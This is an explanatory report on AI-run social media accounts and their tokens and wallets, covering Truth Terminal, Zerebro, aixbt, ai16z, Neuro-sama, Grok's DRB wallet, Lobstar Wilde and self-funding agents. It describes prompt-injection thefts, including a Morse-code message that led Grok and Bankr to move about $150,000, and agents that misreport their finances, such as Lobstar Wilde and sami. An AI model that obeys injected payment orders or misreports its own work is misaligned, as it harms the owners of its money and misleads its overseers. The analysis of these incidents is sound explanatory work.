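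Fartcoin and the original GOAT gift cannot account for all of the $66 million figure. Even at CoinMarketCap's higher peak price, the Fartcoin was worth only $52 million, and the GOAT gift was never worth more than $2.6 million. The other $11 million or so would have to come from the hundreds of smaller tokens, which is possible, but their prices were the least reliable. A total that values half the supply of a coin like SCOOP at its last traded price includes money that nobody could have collected. About $50 million is a better estimate of the headline peak, because it depends mostly on one heavily traded coin.

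### Why $50 million was not $50 million

Many coins trade in an automated pool, which holds tokens and money and exchanges one for the other at any time. In the most common design, software sets the price so that the number of tokens, x, multiplied by the number of dollars, y, stays the same after every trade. The current price of a token is y/x.

Suppose that somebody sells d tokens to the pool, which then holds x + d tokens. To keep the product constant, it can retain only xy/(x + d) dollars. It pays out the rest:

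y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d)

If a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, a token costs $1, and someone with another 20 million tokens appears to own $20 million. If they sell everything, they receive $10 million × 20/30, or $6.7 million. The pool ends up with 30 million tokens and $3.3 million, and the price falls from $1 to 11 cents, so everyone else who owns the token loses 89% on paper.

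Dividing the payout by the headline value, d·y/x, leaves x/(x + d). The fraction that a seller can collect thus depends only on the size of the holding compared with the pool:

| Tokens sold to a pool of 10 million | Headline value | Money received | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 | $0.98 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $909,000 | $0.83 |
| 10 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0.25 |
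| 20 million | $20 million | $6.7 million | $0.11 |

Selling in small portions brings in the same amount as selling all at once, unless other people buy in between. In the example, the first 10 million tokens bring in $5 million and the next 10 million bring in $1.7 million, the same $6.7 million total as a single sale of 20 million.

The pool in this example is invented, and the formula leaves out fees. A real sale would also have gone differently because Fartcoin traded on several large exchanges, where buyers choose the prices they bid. But the basic problem was the same, and it affected some of Truth Terminal's coins more than others. In October 2024, Lazar thought the account could probably sell its GOAT for a good part of the stated value, which is reasonable for 0.19% of a widely traded coin. Its SCOOP was close to unsellable. Even if all the SCOOP it did not own had been in one pool,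 selling its half would have brought in at most half of the headline value, and most of the other owners' tokens were presumably not in a pool.

Selling the tokens was also difficult because people watched Truth Terminal's wallet, and a sale would have looked as if the coin's most famous supporter had lost faith in it. CryptoRank judged that the account could not readily sell the tokens "without essentially killing the projects".

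### The private sale of January 2025

Ayrey announced in January 2025 that Truth Terminal had a foundation and had sold some of its Fartcoin. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, he and the project's financial committee had discussed early that month how to manage the assets without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous buyer's offer for 15 million of the 20 million tokens and completed the sale at noon on 21 January.

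This was an over-the-counter trade, in which the two sides agree on a price directly and the tokens never pass through a pool or an exchange. In the example above, the pool would pay the owner of 20 million tokens an average of 33 cents each, so the owner would do better at any higher private price. The buyer could not get that many tokens from the pool for anything close to $1 each, and would gain if they later proved to be worth more than the private price. A wide range of prices could therefore benefit both. A private sale only postpones the problem if the buyer immediately sells in public, so Ayrey's side required the buyer not to sell in a way that would affect the market price. This protected the value of the 5 million Fartcoin that Truth Terminal kept.

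At the peak two days earlier, 15 million tokens were nominally worth $37 million to $39 million. The proceeds were probably well below that, because the price had since fallen and buyers normally want a discount for a volatile coin with limits on reselling.

Fartcoin's price had peaked before the sale, so the sale cannot have started the decline, which continued afterwards. Edgeman (2026) reported in *Fartcoin Self Reported Market Cap Reaches $133.76 Million (FARTCOIN)* that the coin's market value was $133.76 million by 12 August 2026. That is about 13 cents a token, roughly 95% below the peak. The 15 million tokens would have been worth $2 million by then, so selling was a good decision at almost any price the buyer might plausibly have paid.

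ChainCatcher reports that the foundation then spent part of the proceeds on more GOAT, which it planned to hold for the long term. By August 2026 the coin was at about 1.4 cents, 99% below its peak, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*.

At those August prices, the 5 million Fartcoin left after the sale would be worth about $670,000 and the original 1.93 million GOAT about $27,000, assuming the foundation still holds them. These figures exclude the GOAT it bought in January and whatever remains of the sale money. Ayrey said at the time that the foundation had enough capital to hire a team, make grants and buy computing equipment.

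### Who held the keys

In October 2024, Ayrey wrote that "the wallet of truth_terminal is managed by me", in a statement that IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces. He promised to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity and to leave its holdings untouched until there was a transparent process for making decisions. Blockworks confirms that the bot could not sign transactions at that point. Many people tried to talk it into sending them money, a technique called prompt injection, but Lazar points out that this was futile because every payment had to go through Ayrey.

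Ayrey also owned GOAT. On 21 October he disclosed that people had given him 1.25 million tokens, about two-thirds as many as the bot held. He said he had not traded any of them and that using his inside knowledge for personal gain would go against his integrity. He still had a conflict of interest, because he approved the bot's posts, which could move the price, and his tokens had a headline value of $1.7 million at the November peak. Disclosing the holding let buyers take this conflict into account, and a public ledger makes a promise not to trade easier to check, provided the owner has named all his wallets.

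On 29 October 2024 someone took over Ayrey's X account and used it to promote new coins. Dodge reports that the hacker was a man in Australia who was "rugging people" (getting them to buy a coin and then selling his own share) and who gambled away the money in online casinos. The scheme required only access to Ayrey's account, not the language model or the key to its wallet, because traders had learned that a post from Ayrey or his bot could raise a coin's price.

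Control of the money became more formal in January 2025, when a council began sharing decisions about it with Ayrey. Dodge describes the new foundation as a way for the AI to enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. Legally, this is still an arrangement between people because, as CryptoRank notes, AI agents are not legal entities. The foundation can own tokens and sign contracts, and its custodians can choose to consult the model first. Dodge writes that Truth Terminal has repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all of its memecoin money, which it might have done if it had controlled the wallet.

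The Truth Collective is an organisation meant to own Truth Terminal's assets on its behalf. Its current legal status is uncertain. Ayrey's announcements are good evidence of what he intends, but an entry in a public register would better establish whether the organisation legally exists, who its officers are and what they may do with the assets.

### What a signature proves

A blockchain transfer is valid only if it is digitally signed with the wallet's secret key. The records therefore prove that tokens moved between particular wallets at particular times, and that someone or something with the right key authorised each transfer. They are strong evidence for most of the sums and dates in Truth Terminal's story.

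The signature would look the same whether Ayrey had acted alone, the council had outvoted him, or everyone had followed a suggestion from the model. If a wallet requires several keys, outsiders can see how many key-holders approved a payment, but not whose idea it was. For the January sale, the council's minutes and the model's logs from the weeks before the offer was accepted would show whether anyone asked Truth Terminal about selling its Fartcoin, what it answered, and whether a different answer would have stopped the sale.

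## Other AI accounts with large followings

Other developers attached tokens to AI projects within weeks of GOAT's launch on 10 October 2024. The token for ai16z, a fund that an AI agent would supposedly manage, was on sale by 24 October, and the token for Zerebro, an AI-run account on several networks, appeared a day later. The market commentator aixbt followed before the end of the year. All three projects depended heavily on the price of a token. Neuro-sama, an AI character on the streaming site Twitch, is older than all three and earns money from viewers' subscriptions.

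### Zerebro

Four days after Zerebro's token launched, Jeffy Yu, one of Zerebro's two founders, published a description of how it worked. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (Yu, 2024) lists an OpenAI model as co-author. Yu writes that he fine-tuned Zerebro on "schizophrenic responses" and on conversations copied from Ayrey's Infinite Backrooms, and that it posted autonomously on X, Telegram and Warpcast, a smaller social network.

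Zerebro supposedly remembered past conversations. In such a system, an embedding model turns each conversation into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. When somebody writes to the account, the software converts the message in the same way, finds the most similar conversations in a database (five, in Yu's example) and adds them to the prompt. Most of what the model reads would then be messages from strangers and conversations retrieved by the software. A stranger's remark about frogs could resurface weeks later when someone else mentions frogs.

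The code Yu's paper gives for this memory would not have worked. It sets up a database for lists of 768 numbers, but the embedding model it names, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, produces lists of 1,536, so the database would reject every entry. The code is therefore not evidence that Zerebro had a memory, though it may well have had one. Yu acknowledges that he drafted the paper with GPT-based tools, and one of them may have written the code.

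The paper also reports "high engagement rates" and "numerous" sales of digital art without giving a number for either. Yu argues that talking to people protected Zerebro from model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when developers train models on other models' output. But a retrieval system changes only the prompt, not the model, so it can neither cause nor prevent this kind of collapse.

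Yu's boldest claim is that Zerebro created its own token. He gave it a Solana wallet with a little money and a program called Self-Operating Computer, which lets a model control a mouse and keyboard. Zerebro then supposedly navigated pump.fun, filled in the form and launched a coin that reached a market value of $13 million. Yu says Zerebro entered the total supply, but pump.fun does not ask for that because every coin there gets one billion tokens. He may have been describing token launches in general, or again relying on a chatbot's draft. The paper includes no log of the session.

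Jonathan Beckwith, who had bought the token, sued Yu and his co-founder, Agustín Cortes, in New York in February 2026. No court has ruled on the allegations in *Beckwith v. Yu* (2026), but the complaint cites blockchain transactions that anyone can look up. According to these records, the wallet that created the coin bought 153,285,714.29 tokens, or 15% of the supply, in the same transaction.

The records make it possible to work out what that purchase cost. Pump.fun sets the price of a new coin as if its pool held 30 SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, and keeps the product of the two constant. Someone who is first to buy and pays s SOL therefore receives this many tokens:

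1,073,000,000 × s/(30 + s)

For s = 5, the result is 153,285,714.29 tokens, which matches the complaint to the second decimal place. Someone, or possibly the model, decided to spend 5 SOL on a large share of the supply before anyone else could buy. That was less than $1,000 at the time, plus a small fee. If the coin was worth $13 million four days later, those tokens had a nominal value of $2 million. Yu does not mention the purchase in his paper.

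Buyers who checked pump.fun would have had trouble finding this holding because, according to Beckwith, the site listed a different wallet as the coin's creator. That wallet bought about 1.06 million tokens, or 0.1% of the supply, 86 seconds after the launch, and received 20 million more from the first wallet three days later. The first wallet's purchases eventually came to 17% of the supply.

Beckwith alleges that the founders then used a network of wallets to trade the coin and make it look popular. Ten of the wallets each received exactly 22,991 tokens in a single transaction, traded in the same way, sent their proceeds to the same places and stopped at about the same time. This is strong evidence that one person or program controlled all ten, but weaker evidence of who it was, and Yu has publicly attributed some of the project's wallets to Cortes. Beckwith's lawyers traced more than $12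 million from the wider network to exchanges and other exit points, and they estimate the total at about $50 million.

The complaint is less convincing about the technology. Beckwith alleges that no functioning technology ever existed, but also that the agent's activity required "human configuration, scripting, and manual oversight". A program that posts under supervision still functions, even if its makers exaggerated its independence. The second allegation would be true of most AI-run accounts, including Truth Terminal, but it matters here because Yu had told buyers that Zerebro ran with minimal human involvement.

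In May 2025, Yu staged his own death. His X account announced that a "deadman's switch" had launched a coin in his memory. The coin briefly reached a market value of about $100 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Founder of Zerebro token fakes his death, promotes new "legacy" coin* reports that San Francisco Standard reporters found him at his parents' house. Observers had noticed wallets linked to him selling about $1.3 million worth of Zerebro tokens. Protos' *Zerebro founder Jeffy Yu has allegedly killed himself again* covers claims from February 2026 that he had died on 1 January, which Protos could not verify.

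### aixbt

The account aixbt posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. Its pseudonymous operator, 0rxbt, launched it in late 2024 on Virtuals, a platform where people create AI agents with associated tokens. Anyone who holds AIXBT tokens can use the aixbt Terminal, which analyses market data and traders' mood.

The token therefore has a use besides resale, unlike GOAT. But someone who buys AIXBT tokens on the open market to get access to the Terminal pays another trader instead of paying the operator a monthly subscription, and can resell the tokens later. The operator gains from such a sale only through the tokens it owns or a share of any trading fees, so it still has a strong interest in a high price.

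In March 2025, an intruder took about $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from a wallet that aixbt could use. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* reports that the intruder used malicious prompts, but it also quotes 0rxbt as saying the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". Both can be true if, as 0rxbt said, the intruder had got into the dashboard used to run the agent. Someone with that access could tell the agent to make a payment without having to trick it through a public reply on X.

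Since the intruder behind the theft could give aixbt orders through the dashboard, its operator, 0rxbt, presumably could too, and followers would not be able to tell when aixbt was acting on orders. How often 0rxbt did this is unknown.

### Eliza and ai16z

Eliza is free software for running AI agents, including agents that post on social media. Shaw Walters founded Eliza Labs, the company behind it. Anyone can use the software to set up an account, so many different operators run Eliza accounts, and they can make very different decisions about the seven control steps.

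ElizaOS began as ai16z, a play on a16z, the nickname of Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Its promoters presented an autonomous AI agent as the main decision-maker of a venture fund. The project changed its name in January 2025 after Andreessen's firm objected to the original. Its token reached a market value of about $2.5 billion.

X suspended ElizaOS's own account in June 2025. *Fact Briefing* (2025), the project's summary of that day's news, puts the account's following at 149,000 and attributes the suspension to violations of X's rules for its API, the interface through which software reads and writes posts. The team prepared to move to another network, Farcaster, and changed the Eliza software so that individual users would connect through X's $200-a-month plan.

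Walters and his company gave a different explanation when they sued X in August. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder sues Elon Musk's X over alleged anticompetitive actions* (2025) reports that they accused X of suspending the company's account and his own without a legitimate reason. They alleged that X had extracted technical information from them, launched copycat products and pressed them to buy a licence for $50,000 a month, 250 times the price of the individual plan.

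The June briefing weakens the claim that X had no legitimate reason, because it came from the project and predates the lawsuit. But X could have enforced a real rule selectively to get rid of a competitor, and the briefing does not identify the rule the account broke. The court never decided the matter. MLex's *Eliza Labs, X agree to dismiss US antitrust suit over AI agents* (2025) reports that both sides agreed in December to drop all claims. MLex's *Eliza Labs antitrust claims against X Corp. dismissed by US court* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims against X with prejudice, which means that Eliza Labs cannot bring them again.

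Whatever X's motive, the suspension shows that a platform can stop any AI-run account it hosts from publishing, even if the operator has handed all seven control steps to software. An operator with 149,000 followers also cannot transfer them to another network.

A second lawsuit concerned the fund. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, sued Eliza Labs, Walters and others in April 2026 on behalf of people who had bought the token. He alleged that Walters and other insiders controlled the supposedly autonomous fund, and that they diluted holders' shares when the project exchanged its old token for a new one.

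Walters called the claims ridiculous but settled, saying the project could not afford to fight them. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the settlement took the remaining treasury. In August 2026 he declared the token dead, announced that the foundation was closing and promised to continue the software without a token. The settlement is poor evidence either way about who ran the fund, because a defendant who has run out of money may settle even if the case against them is weak.

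By then the token's market value was about $305,000, according to The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'*. A $10,000 purchase at the peak would have been worth $1.22 if the buyer's share of the supply had stayed the same, and less if the exchange of tokens did dilute existing holders.

### Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is a VTuber, a streamer who appears as an animated character. People voice and control most VTubers, but a language model writes what Neuro-sama says. A programmer known as Vedal made the first version in 2018 as a bot for the rhythm game *osu!*, and later developed it into a full character. By early 2025 the channel had around 700,000 followers, according to Creator Handbook's *AI VTuber Neuro-Sama breaks Twitch Hype Train record*.

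Viewers pay Neuro-sama's Twitch channel through monthly subscriptions, which they can also buy for one another, and small donations called Bits. A burst of payments starts a Hype Train, a public counter that rises through levels as long as viewers keep paying. On 1 January 2025, the channel's Hype Train reached level 111, a record at the time, with 84,904 subscriptions and more than 1.2 million Bits. At roughly $5 each, the subscriptions cost viewers about $425,000 before Twitch took its share. The Bits were worth a cent each to the channel, or about $12,000 in total.

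A year later, the channel reached level 126 and became the most-subscribed on Twitch. *Twitch's most subscribed streamer is not human*, from TechRadar, reports more than 160,000 active subscribers, against about 74,000 for Jynxzi, the leading human streamer. *An AI-powered VTuber has become the top Twitch streamer* (Colombo, 2026) reports 296,482, citing the tracking site Twitch Tracker. Subscriptions were rising quickly, so the counts may differ because they come from different days.

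Subscriptions to Vedal987's Twitch channel rose from about 7,500 to over 150,000 in five days. Of the 162,000 subscriptions then active, about 158,000 (98%) were gifts from other viewers, according to Spilled's *Vedal987 hits 162,000 active Twitch subscriptions and becomes the platform's most-subscribed channel*. One viewer can buy a hundred subscriptions for people who never asked for them, so the record is a better measure of how much money fans spent than of how many fans there were.

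Jynxzi was back in first place by 26 January, Horetski (2026) reported in *Jynxzi dethrones Vedal987's AI VTuber Neuro-sama as most-subscribed Twitch streamer*. Vedal987's channel hadn't necessarily become less popular in those three weeks. Gifted subscriptions usually last a month, so many of them may have been expiring.

Vedal supervises Neuro-sama differently from how Ayrey supervised Truth Terminal. Because Neuro-sama talks live, Vedal has no time to read twenty drafts and choose the funniest. He mostly has to influence it beforehand, through the model and its instructions, or afterwards, by answering it on air. The channel carries his name, and he often appears on it.

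In one of the record attempts, a second AI character, Evil Neuro, led the calls for people to keep the Hype Train going by giving more money. Vedal, who operates the AI and would receive the money, then joined the stream and asked viewers to "give it a rest", according to Robots Over Dinosaurs' *This AI VTuber Just Beat A Huge Twitch Record*.

Vedal has less reason than a token's promoters to exaggerate the AI's independence. His arguments with the character are part of the entertainment, and a subscription is worth no less if viewers learn that he had a hand in a joke. A token's price can fall sharply on the same news, as GOAT's did over the spelling errors. Subscriptions also can't be resold, so nobody subscribes hoping to get their money back from a later fan. Because the comparison includes only one subscription-funded account, some of these differences may be due more to Vedal than to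 subscriptions.

### Why famous accounts are a poor guide

These accounts are known because they became popular or expensive. The press almost never covers an account that posted briefly to a few followers, even if it ran on the same software as a famous one. The right comparison for aixbt would be every agent launched on Virtuals, including those that nobody read.

A simple model shows how misleading the famous cases can be. Suppose developers launch 10,000 AI-run accounts, and the share with more than x followers is 100/x for any x of at least 100. These numbers are invented, but social media typically has a few very large accounts and many small ones.

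| Followers | Accounts above that number |
|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10 |
| 1 million | 1 |

A journalist who profiles the ten largest accounts will describe audiences at least 500 times the size of the median account's. If developers launch ten times as many accounts and nothing else changes, a hundred will pass 100,000 followers instead of ten. Readers will then see ten times as many success stories, even though a new account's chance of success hasn't changed.

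The available figures for tokens are similarly lopsided. Of the hundreds of tokens that people sent to Truth Terminal, only GOAT and Fartcoin are known to have passed $1 billion in market value. Even the tokens that failed had an advantage over most coins on pump.fun, because their promoters had placed them in the best-known AI wallet.

Reports also tend to quote peak figures. In August 2025, The Block still described Eliza's software as "$2.5 billion-valued". According to ElizaOS, the token had traded at 17 cents in June, and with about 1.1 billion tokens in existence, that put their total value at less than $200 million. Adding up such figures from several articles combines peaks from different months, so the sum is higher than the actual total was at any one time.

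Lawsuits introduce another bias. Much of the detailed evidence about Zerebro's wallets exists because buyers lost enough money to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Burwick Law brought the cases over both Zerebro and ai16z, which partly explains why the accusations are similar. Operators of small or honest projects rarely have to defend themselves in court, so outsiders know much less about how they divided the control steps.

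### What the cases have in common

In all four cases, a language model did much of the writing, while people had set up the system and, as far as the evidence shows, could reach or redirect the money. The makers of ai16z and Zerebro advertised much more autonomy than buyers later believed they had received. Still, these cases show that an AI-run account can attract a large audience with or without a token.

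These cases do not establish that the AI caused the coins' success. GOAT, Fartcoin, ai16z and Zerebro all launched within sixteen days, during a boom in which traders were buying many kinds of memecoin. Peanut the Squirrel, a coin about a real squirrel that had recently died, passed $1 billion that November without an AI-run account behind it. The AI projects also copied one another, so they are closer to one success and its imitators than to four independent experiments. Zerebro learned from the Infinite Backrooms, and Yu cited Truth Terminal as proof that an AI's stories could move markets.

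Even without a boom, it would be hard to tell how much of an AI account's popularity came from the quality of its posts and how much from the novelty of its being an AI. Horse_ebooks was popular as a supposed bot while a person was writing its posts. A fairer test would compare accounts with the same subject, starting audience and publicity, some written by people and others by language models. It would also separately vary whether followers were told that the writer was a person or an AI.

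The table compares the four projects by audience, money and control. Where the founders and the people suing them disagree, it gives both versions.

| | aixbt | Zerebro | ai16z and Eliza | Neuro-sama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Cryptocurrency traders on X | Users of X, Telegram and Warpcast | 149,000 followers of the project's X account, June 2025 | About 700,000 Twitch followers, early 2025 |
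| Main source of money | A token that gives access to its analysis | A token and digital art | A token | Subscriptions and Bits |
| Setting its character | Presumably 0rxbt | Yu, through the training texts | Each agent's operator | Vedal |
| Choosing what it reads | Software, and anyone with access to the dashboard | Software that retrieves old conversations, according to Yu | Each agent's operator | Largely viewers and Vedal, in live conversation |
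| Drafting | The model | The model | The model, in agents that use the software | The model |
| Picking and publishing | Software, with an unknown amount of human direction | Software, according to Yu; software under manual oversight, according to *Beckwith v. Yu* | Usually software, if the platform allows it | Software, live on air |
| Holding the money | A wallet that the agent could use | The founders, according to *Beckwith v. Yu* | Insiders, according to the lawsuit | Vedal |
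| Deciding how to spend it | The agent, which would also obey the dashboard | The founders, according to *Beckwith v. Yu* | An AI agent, according to the project; insiders, according to the lawsuit | Vedal |
| Latest reported state | Lost about $100,000 in March 2025 | Founders sued in February 2026 | Token abandoned and foundation closing in August 2026; software continues | Most-subscribed Twitch channel for part of January 2026 |

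## AI accounts with their own wallets

Every payment from Truth Terminal's wallet had to go through Ayrey. Other developers have connected language models directly to payment software, so that text from the model can trigger a payment without anyone's approval. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine cryptocurrency and AI, calls this automation rather than autonomy, because an operator can still shut down the model or the servers it runs on.

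### Grok and the DebtReliefBot token

On 7 March 2025, an X user asked Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the network, to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB. The token launched through Bankr, a bot that creates and trades coins for people who post requests on X. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, writes that the user launched the token, but the software must have recorded Grok as the creator, because Grok received the creator's share of the trading fees.

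Neither company had planned to give Grok money, but Bankr automatically sets up a wallet for every X account that interacts with it. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls its wallet. Grok's account publishes whatever the model writes in reply to strangers, so anyone who could get Grok to write a payment order could spend its money. The rule is reasonable for human users because they decide what to post.

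DRB's market capitalisation passed $40 million before settling at around $18 million, according to Coinlive. Grok had only suggested names in a few replies, but BlockTempo, a Chinese-language news site, put the total fees paid to Grok's wallet from DRB and several other coins at more than $182,600.

Somebody soon claimed Grok's creator fees on its behalf, which moved them into its Bankr wallet, and then tricked it into sending the money on. Anyone could claim a creator's fees this way, 0xDeployer explained in a post dated 7 March. Bankr's developers responded by making their bot ignore Grok. By then, the exchanges between the two bots had produced 17 tokens, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025).

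The second theft came in May 2026. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, and Bankr transferred 3 billion DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of Grok's wallet, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026). Bankr should have ignored Grok's replies, but its developers had dropped that safeguard when they rewrote the software, as 0xDeployer admitted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The developers have since added a stricter version.

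Both thefts were prompt injections. A language model receives its operator's instructions, strangers' messages and any web pages it consults as one long text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts it should follow. A stranger can therefore write something that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. In the May theft, the attacker didn't need the wallet's secret key. Grok apparently decoded the Morse message in a public reply, and Bankr treated that reply as a request from the wallet's owner. Both bots did roughly what their developers had built them to do.

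Training a model to spot such tricks helps, but attackers can keep rewording them. Rules in the payment software are more dependable because they apply no matter what the model writes. Bankr's block on Grok was one such rule, and a limit on the size of each payment would be another. These rules might not have prevented the theft from aixbt, where the intruder had got into the operator's dashboard.

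ThreatCluster reports that the attacker returned about 80% of the money taken from Grok's wallet and that DRB's price temporarily fell 40%. A group called the DRB Task Force told BeInCrypto that the attacker offered to return the money only after community members obtained his personal details.

### Lobstar Wilde's $442,000 gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, set up the X account Lobstar Wilde in February 2026. He used OpenClaw, free software that wakes an agent at regular intervals so it can act without waiting for a message. On 20 February, according to ForkLog, he gave the bot a wallet holding $50,000 worth of SOL. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) describes its task as turning that into $1 million. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, Pash recalls telling it to be itself and have fun.

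Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, gave the bot 5% of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of the trading fees. The bot routinely found someone begging in its replies, bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent it to them and mocked them in a post. The posts drew attention to the token, people traded it, and the fees went back into the wallet.

On 22 February, a user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, worth about $442,000 on paper. It then posted that it had tried to send "four dollars" and given away "a quarter million". Both figures were far too low, so the bot's posts are not a reliable record of its finances.

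Pash traced the mistake to a crash several hours earlier. The model had produced a name for one of its software tools that exceeded its provider's 200-character limit. The name stayed in the conversation, and OpenClaw sent the whole conversation with each request, so the provider rejected every later request.

When a conversation gets long, OpenClaw normally has the model save important facts to files and then summarise the older messages. Both steps require a working model, so neither could happen after the crash. Pash started a new conversation. The files describing the bot's character and tools had survived, but no file recorded that the wallet already held about 50 million tokens.

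Pash told the bot to read its old conversations. After reading them, it resumed its habit of sending tokens to people who begged for them, but it had not recovered a record of its wallet balance. When the next request came, it bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR. It then checked the wallet, mistook all 52 million tokens there for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

At the price implied by Whale Alert's figures, $300 would have bought about 36,000 tokens, so the payment was nearly 1,500 times too large. Checking the balance before the purchase as well as after it, or limiting gifts to $1,000, would have caught the error.

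Other observers blamed a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the interface. Pash's explanation fits better, because a decimal error would be unlikely to match the wallet's exact balance. However, he is still the only witness to what the bot had in its memory, and the mistake was excellent publicity for the account. The saved conversations would show whether he is right.

The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000 and kept the rest, so that figure is the minimum he collected. It is far below the tokens' headline value, but about 125 times what he had asked for.

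Strangers had given the bot nearly all the tokens it sent, so Pash had not lost $450,000 of his own money either. People mocked the mistake on X, which led to more trading and more fees. Pash said the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, though some of that may have been LOBSTAR valued at the latest price. Fees from speculators had more than covered his original $50,000.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

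Running an agent costs money even when it does nothing useful, because it sends a request to the model each time it wakes. An agent that wakes every five minutes sends 288 requests a day, which at three cents each costs $8.64.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent can fund itself only if its expected revenue covers the cost of its model, servers, storage and transaction fees. An agent that starts with B dollars, spends c dollars a day and earns a smaller amount, r dollars a day, runs out of money after B/(c − r) days. If it starts with $100 and spends $10 a day, it lasts 10 days with no earnings, 20 days if it earns $5 a day, and indefinitely if it earns $10 a day.

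On 17 February 2026, Sigil Wen announced the Automaton, an agent that has to pay its own running costs. His definition of an automaton includes the line "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The software checks the agent's wallet at every wake-up, cuts spending when the balance is low and stops at zero. The Automaton runs on Conway Cloud, Wen's service for renting servers and models, which accepts payment in stablecoins (tokens designed to stay worth one dollar) and requires no account or proof of identity.

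In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen claimed that thousands of agents were already running and competing for revenue on prediction markets and through software subscriptions. He also said that they used up $1,000 in server credits within minutes, which shows how fast they could spend but not how much they earned. Christopher wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale.

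Christopher also reports that Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, objected that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. An agent that pays its own bills can run for months without anyone asking whether it is doing anything worthwhile, whereas a person paying those bills would regularly have reason to ask. The software engineer Nader Dabit replied that people in cryptocurrency have always made progress by releasing strange experiments before anyone understood their value.

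On another platform, build or die, people give an agent a deposit, a computer and a wallet, and the agent stops when the deposit runs out. The Product Hunt launch notice, *build or die*, reports that 13 of the first 23 agents had stopped. One had built 35 apps to try to keep going. In May 2026 or later, the platform's page *The Graveyard* listed 66 stopped agents with their "last words". Not all 66 were failed businesses, since they include some that their users had switched off and at least one that only wrote the date to a file.

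*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes six OpenClaw-based agents that posted on X. The researchers ran them for about twelve weeks from late March 2026. The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day.

On its 79th day, an agent called sami published a book of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought it for $5, equal to eight hours of the new allowance. The researchers call this the first income that an OpenLife agent earned on its own, outside any assigned task.

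The agent published different figures in its samiopenlife post *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, reporting a budget of $30 a day and $50 earned from a single contract to build a bot. The spending figure is 79 × $30, so it was calculated from the budget rather than from actual costs. The researchers' figures suggest that an agent could have spent only about $1,100 in that time. The $50 may have come from a job the researchers arranged, which would explain why they did not count it, or the model may have made it up. The post ends by asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays, so reporting a large deficit also helped the sales pitch.

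The post lists several failed attempts to find work. Two writing platforms shut down the agent's accounts, one marketplace for agents rejected all its bids, and another produced no jobs. Masumori and colleagues blame the shortfall partly on such barriers, which exist because websites expect human users, and partly on the agents themselves. They found that a model able to solve a problem it is given was much worse at finding problems whose solutions would support it.

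### Why iLands agents asked for $20

In August and September 2026, journalists and academics began receiving emails from AI agents that needed money. The agents came from iLands, a platform that the start-up PawLogic had launched in late July. Anyone can use it to create an agent with a name, a picture and a long-term memory. Many also post on social media. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports that 5,210 of 77,508 active agents had acted through X accounts by 23 October.

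An agent called Yun wrote to the news site Futurism, saying it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. It reported that its service listing had "zero orders in 26 days" and that every action drained its token budget, which made looking for work "a survival mechanic". Tangermann (2026) notes in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

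Other agents offered to fact-check articles, describe surveillance footage or explain what an AI agent is. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen offers in three days, most of them to do his research for around $25, he writes in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for a donation or paid work, he told Koebler (*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, 2026).

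PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and added an unsubscribe option. He said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. That may be true of the individual emails, but PawLogic had designed the conditions under which an agent would write them.

Tang described the design in a statement that Smith (2026) reproduced. The platform's tokens are a unit of account, each worth about a tenth of a cent of computing, and are unrelated to memecoins. A new agent receives 3,000 to 10,000 tokens ($3 to $10) and spends about 230 a day, so its starting balance lasts 13 to 43 days if it earns nothing. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest", which Tang calls recoverable. PawLogic's launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026), confirms that a dormant agent keeps its history and assets.

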